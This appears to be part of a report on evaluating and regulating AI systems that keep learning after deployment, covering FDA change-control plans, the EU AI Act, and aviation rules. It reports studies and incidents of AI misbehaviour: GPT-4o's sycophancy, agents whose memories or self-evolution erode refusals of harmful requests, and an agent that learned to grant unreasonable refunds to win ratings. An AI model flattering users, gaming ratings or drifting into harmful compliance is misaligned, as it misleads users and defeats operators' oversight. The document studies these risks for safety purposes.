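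The update's offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

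OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If Cursor took two days to notice a similar problem, it could have updated Composer nine more times by then.

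If OpenAI had counted only thumbs-down ratings as errors, neither cumulative loss nor final test loss would have shown the sycophancy. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer today and make worse decisions for months because of it, which a short A/B test can't detect.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and long-term satisfaction, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Most of these changes improve what OpenAI measures before a release, but they don't test how a model's behaviour changes as it accumulates memories. OpenAI had seen cases where users' stored memories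 made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

### Agents that learn with fixed weights

According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep long-term memories of their users. Assistants increasingly store these memories as text and insert them into later conversations. Each user's memory therefore creates a different snapshot of the assistant.

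*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's own learning. In one experiment, a coding agent summarised what it had learned from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. In another, software spent 20 rounds looking for a better sequence of steps for solving coding tasks. The researchers then tested both systems with requests for harmful code.

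| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful result, before | Harmful result, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Sequence of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new sequence of steps, which generated three solutions and combined them, looked harmless, but it tended to favour the most detailed solution, which could also be the most harmful. Instructing the agent with memory to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

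Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues trained models on tasks the models had generated themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. In a simulation of customer service, they tested an agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed, so a final test at round 50 would have given no warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings. The agent's logs support this explanation, but ten queries are too few to measure the size of the drop precisely.

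Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience alone can make an agent less safe. Seven models collected experience from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before. Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also tested five of the models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the experience. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that succeeded.

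| Model | Before learning | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience seems to be responsible for the decline in safety. Zhao and colleagues point out that the experience describes how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Safety fell early in learning and was still getting worse in runs of more than 800 steps. When the agents also stored examples of refusing harmful requests, they became safer but refused more harmless ones.

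A record of use wouldn't have shown this decline, because the agents received only harmless tasks while they were learning. An operator could see a clean record and steadily improving performance while the risk from harmful requests was increasing. A final test that includes harmful requests is the better measure here, as long as it takes place after the agent has learned.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents learn habits that cause harm on ordinary tasks. They gave newer models a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent did five tasks during which it could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave the agent five more tasks, in which those revisions might do harm. One agent, for example, had made a tool that removed private details only if asked.

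Agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests after learning and none without it. This contrast greatly exaggerates the effect of learning, because the researchers had searched for tasks that produced it. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks, the failure rates were 32.2% with learning and 24.3% without. These figures also come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail this way in ordinary use. In the 720 tests, learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a developer who measured only usefulness would probably have approved the changes.

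The risk is greater if some of the experience comes from an attacker. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents alternating malicious and harmless tasks, cleared everything except their saved skills, then gave them three final harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, but only 15 carried the harm over into the final tasks. For the other six, a final test would have shown no carried-over harm, although a later task might trigger the unsafe skills.

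Mao and colleagues then checked each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent retrieved it for a later task. On one agent, this cut harmful results in the final tasks from 16 of 75 (21.3%) to 3 of 75 (4.0%). The agent could still relearn unsafe behaviour after such a repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that few studies test agents again once they have resumed learning. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the part of a system that changes itself is almost always a single sandboxed component, which researchers test against a fixed benchmark. Products that combine several kinds of learning could behave differently.

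### What system cards test

When AI companies release a new model, they often publish a system card that reports how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes evaluations done before deployment. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitored its use inside the company. Internal use can reveal problems that develop over time, but employees' tasks and stored memories may differ from the public's.

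OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later, the company expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Those settings include use with a user's accumulated memory.

It is unclear whether either company runs its full safety tests on models with months of accumulated memory. Before release, nobody has used the new model long enough to build up such a memory, so testers would have to invent one or take one from an earlier model. The second option is realistic because companies replace their models often. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. If users' memories stay in place when a company changes the model, the new model starts with a memory that an older one helped create.

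Some developers already base tests on their own long-running agents. Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents* describes tests based on agents run by the company, which makes software for agents with memory. They include an office manager and a support agent. A laboratory could also give agents like these harmful requests. If it tested the stored memories of 300 randomly chosen users, with their permission, and found no failures, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of users' memories lead to a failure on that test, which could still mean almost 5 million people on a service with 500 million users.

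## What do regulators require of systems that keep learning?

Most regulators approve one snapshot of a system and treat every later version as a change that needs its own justification. American and European rules also let developers describe some changes in advance and make them later without a new review. China's rules for medical devices forbid learning during use, and Europe's aviation guidance doesn't cover it. None of these regimes limits the total harm a learning system may do before it loses its approval.

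| Regime | What the rules accept | Evidence before release | Tracked after release | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | One version, plus planned changes | Tests on separate data, and a test plan for each change | Adverse events and performance | A significant change outside the plan, or a departure from its methods |
| EU high-risk AI | One system, plus changes fixed in advance | A conformity assessment | Performance and serious incidents | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
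| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk | No prior approval | The developer's own risk assessment | Serious incidents and use | A material change in the model, its use or its risks |
| European aviation | A frozen model | Analysis, tests and a controlled development process | Safety occurrences | A change to the approved design |

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on software that learns. The paper distinguished locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until their makers change them, from adaptive algorithms, which learn from new data without manual changes. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, an adaptive algorithm may therefore give a different output for the same input than it did when the FDA cleared it.

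Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019) reports that the FDA had so far authorised only locked algorithms, whose makers validated each update. Locked algorithms differ from those that keep learning partly in degree, since a locked algorithm with regular new versions is an online learner that updates in tested batches. FDA slides in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) show a spectrum from infrequent updates by people to frequent updates by computers.

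The discussion paper set no policy. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) noted that the FDA thought it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole approach. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a device, and the maker doesn't need to apply again for changes that follow the plan.

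### The three parts of a change plan

The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the system, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve to pass.
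- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but once the FDA authorises a maker's plan, the maker must follow it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA can go to court to have it seized.

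A plan might allow the maker to retrain the device on more data, connect it to new scanner models, or tune a version for a particular group of patients, but it can't give the device a new intended use. The FDA also recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The FDA therefore approves a range of changes and a test for each one. A maker can't release each new model just because its training method usually produces good ones.

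The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. Makers are also expected to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it, which protects against bio-creep. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before those changes, which limits drift from one product to the next. Once the changed version has received its own clearance, it can serve as the comparison.

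### A patient monitor that retrains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it catches, must stay within a set margin of the original's.

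The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker then needs about 1,770 episodes to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally sensitive new version is within the margin. (This treats the 90% as exactly known and uses a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.) If the participating hospitals together record five episodes a day, collecting that many takes almost a year.

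Comparing each update with the original version stops these losses from adding up over several updates, but a single loss of 2 percentage points still means 200 more missed episodes in every 10,000. A reduction in false alarms may justify that loss, because staff who hear fewer false alarms may respond better to real ones. But the plan limits only the loss per episode, so the total loss keeps growing as the system is used.

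If a version fails its test, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The maker may test again if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a sensor was broken, but each repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass. The guidance calls for makers to explain how they will avoid overfitting to test data they reuse. It doesn't call for an error budget across the series of updates.

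In a second version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings listed the change, but the maker still needs a new application because it used a different standard for correct answers than the plan specified.

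Makers have also used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Fibresolve is a locked device with an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in subgroups of patients. The evidence was a final test on a frozen snapshot, as it would have been for a new device.

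### Can an authorised device update itself?

In principle, the FDA accepts applications for devices that keep learning. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for device makers, Nicholas Petrick of the FDA confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously. The guidance says the FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what those updates may change. It also allows for local updates, which give different hospitals different versions. If 200 hospitals each had their own version of the patient monitor, the test above would take about 354,000 episodes.

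No authorised plan is publicly known to let a device learn continuously without human review, though one could exist, because public summaries of plans may leave out trade secrets. FDA staff at the webinar urged makers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying, but named no device that used them. *AEGIS*, which proposes a monitoring system for medical AI, reports that these devices are generally locked once on the market. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical AI devices by June 2026.

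An automatic update would also need an automatic test. Software could run a stored test set after every retraining and install the new version only if it passed. But doing this every day would reuse the same test cases, which causes the problem described in section 5. A stored test set also can't reveal a change in the patients.

The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make changes. Its guidance suggests that they explain how they would track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and when they would go back to an earlier version. The guiding principles that the FDA published with the British and Canadian regulators also call for ways to detect a failing change and to stop or reverse it.

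This kind of tracking matters because, as *AEGIS* points out, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline. If the patient monitor's sensitivity slipped from 90% to 85% over two years, it would miss 500 more episodes in every 10,000. Each would look like the misses doctors already expected. A total would show the decline, but only if somebody also recorded the episodes that raised no alarm.

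### China's ban on learning in use

China's National Medical Products Administration doesn't allow a medical device to learn while it is in use. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that the algorithm must be locked so that identical inputs give identical results. Manufacturers can still release new versions. A change of algorithm normally requires a new review, but retraining on new data requires one only if the new version's performance differs from that of the last registered version by a statistically significant amount.

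The result of this second rule depends heavily on the size of the test. Suppose measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%. If each version was tested on 200 ill patients, the difference isn't statistically significant, and the maker can handle the update through its own quality system. With 2,000 patients each, the same fall is significant and triggers a review. A maker that tests fewer patients is therefore less likely to need a review. In the FDA's patient monitor example, by contrast, the maker has to show that any loss is small, which is harder with a small test.

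### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before release, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. An outside body assesses some systems, but many providers assess their own.

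Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, so they don't require a new assessment.

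It is unclear how wide those limits can be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. A provider might list every type of retraining and the test for each. Or it might try to promise only that accuracy will stay above 90%, which would cover almost any update and could hide a complete failure in one small group of patients. The FDA's guidance is much more specific about the detail required.

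Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Suppose two regions have the same number of payments and the same rate of fraud, but a bank's filter sends investigators 80% of payments from the first region and 20% from the second. The investigators will find four times as much fraud in the first region. If the filter retrains on these findings, it may send them even more payments from there. The filter will look accurate because nobody checks most of the payments from the second region. The Act requires measures against such feedback loops but sets no numerical limit.

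Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life after release, and to check that it still complies. This could catch a gradual decline. Article 73 separately requires them to report any serious incident, including a death or serious harm to health, usually within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death. They don't have to report small errors, however many, unless together the errors amount to serious harm.

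The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Medical devices in Europe must also satisfy a separate device law. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an update may count as a significant change under that law as well as a substantial modification under the AI Act. The cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to sell a model that never changes. The proposed reform would add change plans to the device law, but only for changes that makers can predict at the time of application.

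### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers don't need approval before release, but those whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models and reduce the risks. They can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

Under the Code, developers carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model. They also run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example after a set amount of time or computing power, or when more users gain access. If they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, they must reassess the risks and update their report to the EU's AI Office. The Code's examples include further training or new tools that materially change what the model can do, a material change in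 how people use it, and serious incidents or near misses. For their most capable models, developers also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code doesn't give a numerical threshold for a material change. This works well enough for a large upgrade but less well for a model that changes a little every few hours. At the pace of Cursor's Composer, a model would produce about 880 snapshots between two six-monthly reports. The combined effect of these updates might be material even if no single update was. A developer could detect this by comparing each snapshot with the last one that was fully assessed, as the FDA recommends for devices, but the Code leaves the choice of trigger points largely to developers.

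### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, which excludes learning in operation. Developers can retrain a model on the ground, but the new version goes through the approval process for changes to an approved design. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have drafted a joint standard with a similar scope, dealing with models that finish learning before they enter service. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

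Part of the reason is the level of safety aviation requires. For large aircraft, the probability of a catastrophic failure must be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Regulators therefore rely on evidence about how engineers designed, built and checked the system, and an update in flight can make that evidence out of date.

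A 2015 study for NASA by the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, identified the same difficulty in civil aviation, where certification assumes that developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. But the study also described how an adaptive controller, which changes how it moves the control surfaces as the aircraft's behaviour changes, could help a pilot keep control after damage. A fixed controller may be easier to certify but perform worse in an emergency that its designers didn't foresee.

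### The case for and against freezing

Chinese regulators want a locked device to give the same results each time, and EASA's guidance relies on the same property. This is useful because tests before release apply to the version that people will use, and if a patient is harmed, investigators can run that version on the same data to see what it did. With a system that updates after every case, they could do this only if the operator had kept the version that made the decision.

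*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* gives the main argument against freezing a model. Changes in patients, medical practice and measuring equipment gradually make a frozen model less accurate, and a model that adapts can compensate. The FDA also considers improvement through updates, including learning from real-world data, one of the greatest potential benefits of AI in medicine.

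Both arguments are partly right. Risk depends on the system and on the cases it receives, and freezing controls only the system. The fraud filter in section 2 became far less accurate although the filter had not changed. But updates can make a system perform worse when conditions change. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, even carefully tested updates left the software less sensitive than the version that was never updated.

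Change plans are a compromise in which the system stays frozen between updates and each update has to pass a test. This seems sensible for most medical devices. Its main weakness is in handling unexpected changes, such as a new disease. If the plan doesn't cover the necessary retraining, the maker has to apply again, and patients meanwhile get either an outdated device or none.

### Limits on accumulated harm

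The medical and AI rules set conditions for releasing a version and for reporting what goes wrong. They don't set a number of errors or injuries after which approval automatically ends. A regulator can withdraw a product that does too much harm, but it has to decide how much harm justifies withdrawal. Aviation regulators also have to make this decision. In 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, although no rule had set that number as the limit.

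Aviation's target of one in a billion is closer to a limit on harm, but it applies to each flight hour. At that rate, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have an expected 0.003 failures a year of each catastrophic type, and a fleet ten times as large would have ten times as many. Engineers also show by analysis, before approval, that a design meets the target, so later accidents aren't deducted from it.

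*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint, proposes a limit that does depend on the record, for robots that work near people. Each authorisation would cover one robot doing one type of task at one site. The more freely a robot learns, the less autonomy it could have. Robots with frozen models or tested updates could reach the second-highest of six autonomy levels. Robots that learn on site could reach the level below that, and those that learn from a whole fleet could generally reach one level lower still. A minor injury or near miss would automatically suspend the authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment would revoke it.

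Each authorisation would start as provisional. To earn full status in a place such as a hospital, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours caused by its own behaviour. Eide and Holt say that no experiment has validated these thresholds. 400 hours is also too short to show that a robot meets the intervention limit. Even with no interventions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. The robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to show with 95% confidence that it was within the limit. If it kept learning during those hours, the result would apply only to the average of its snapshots.
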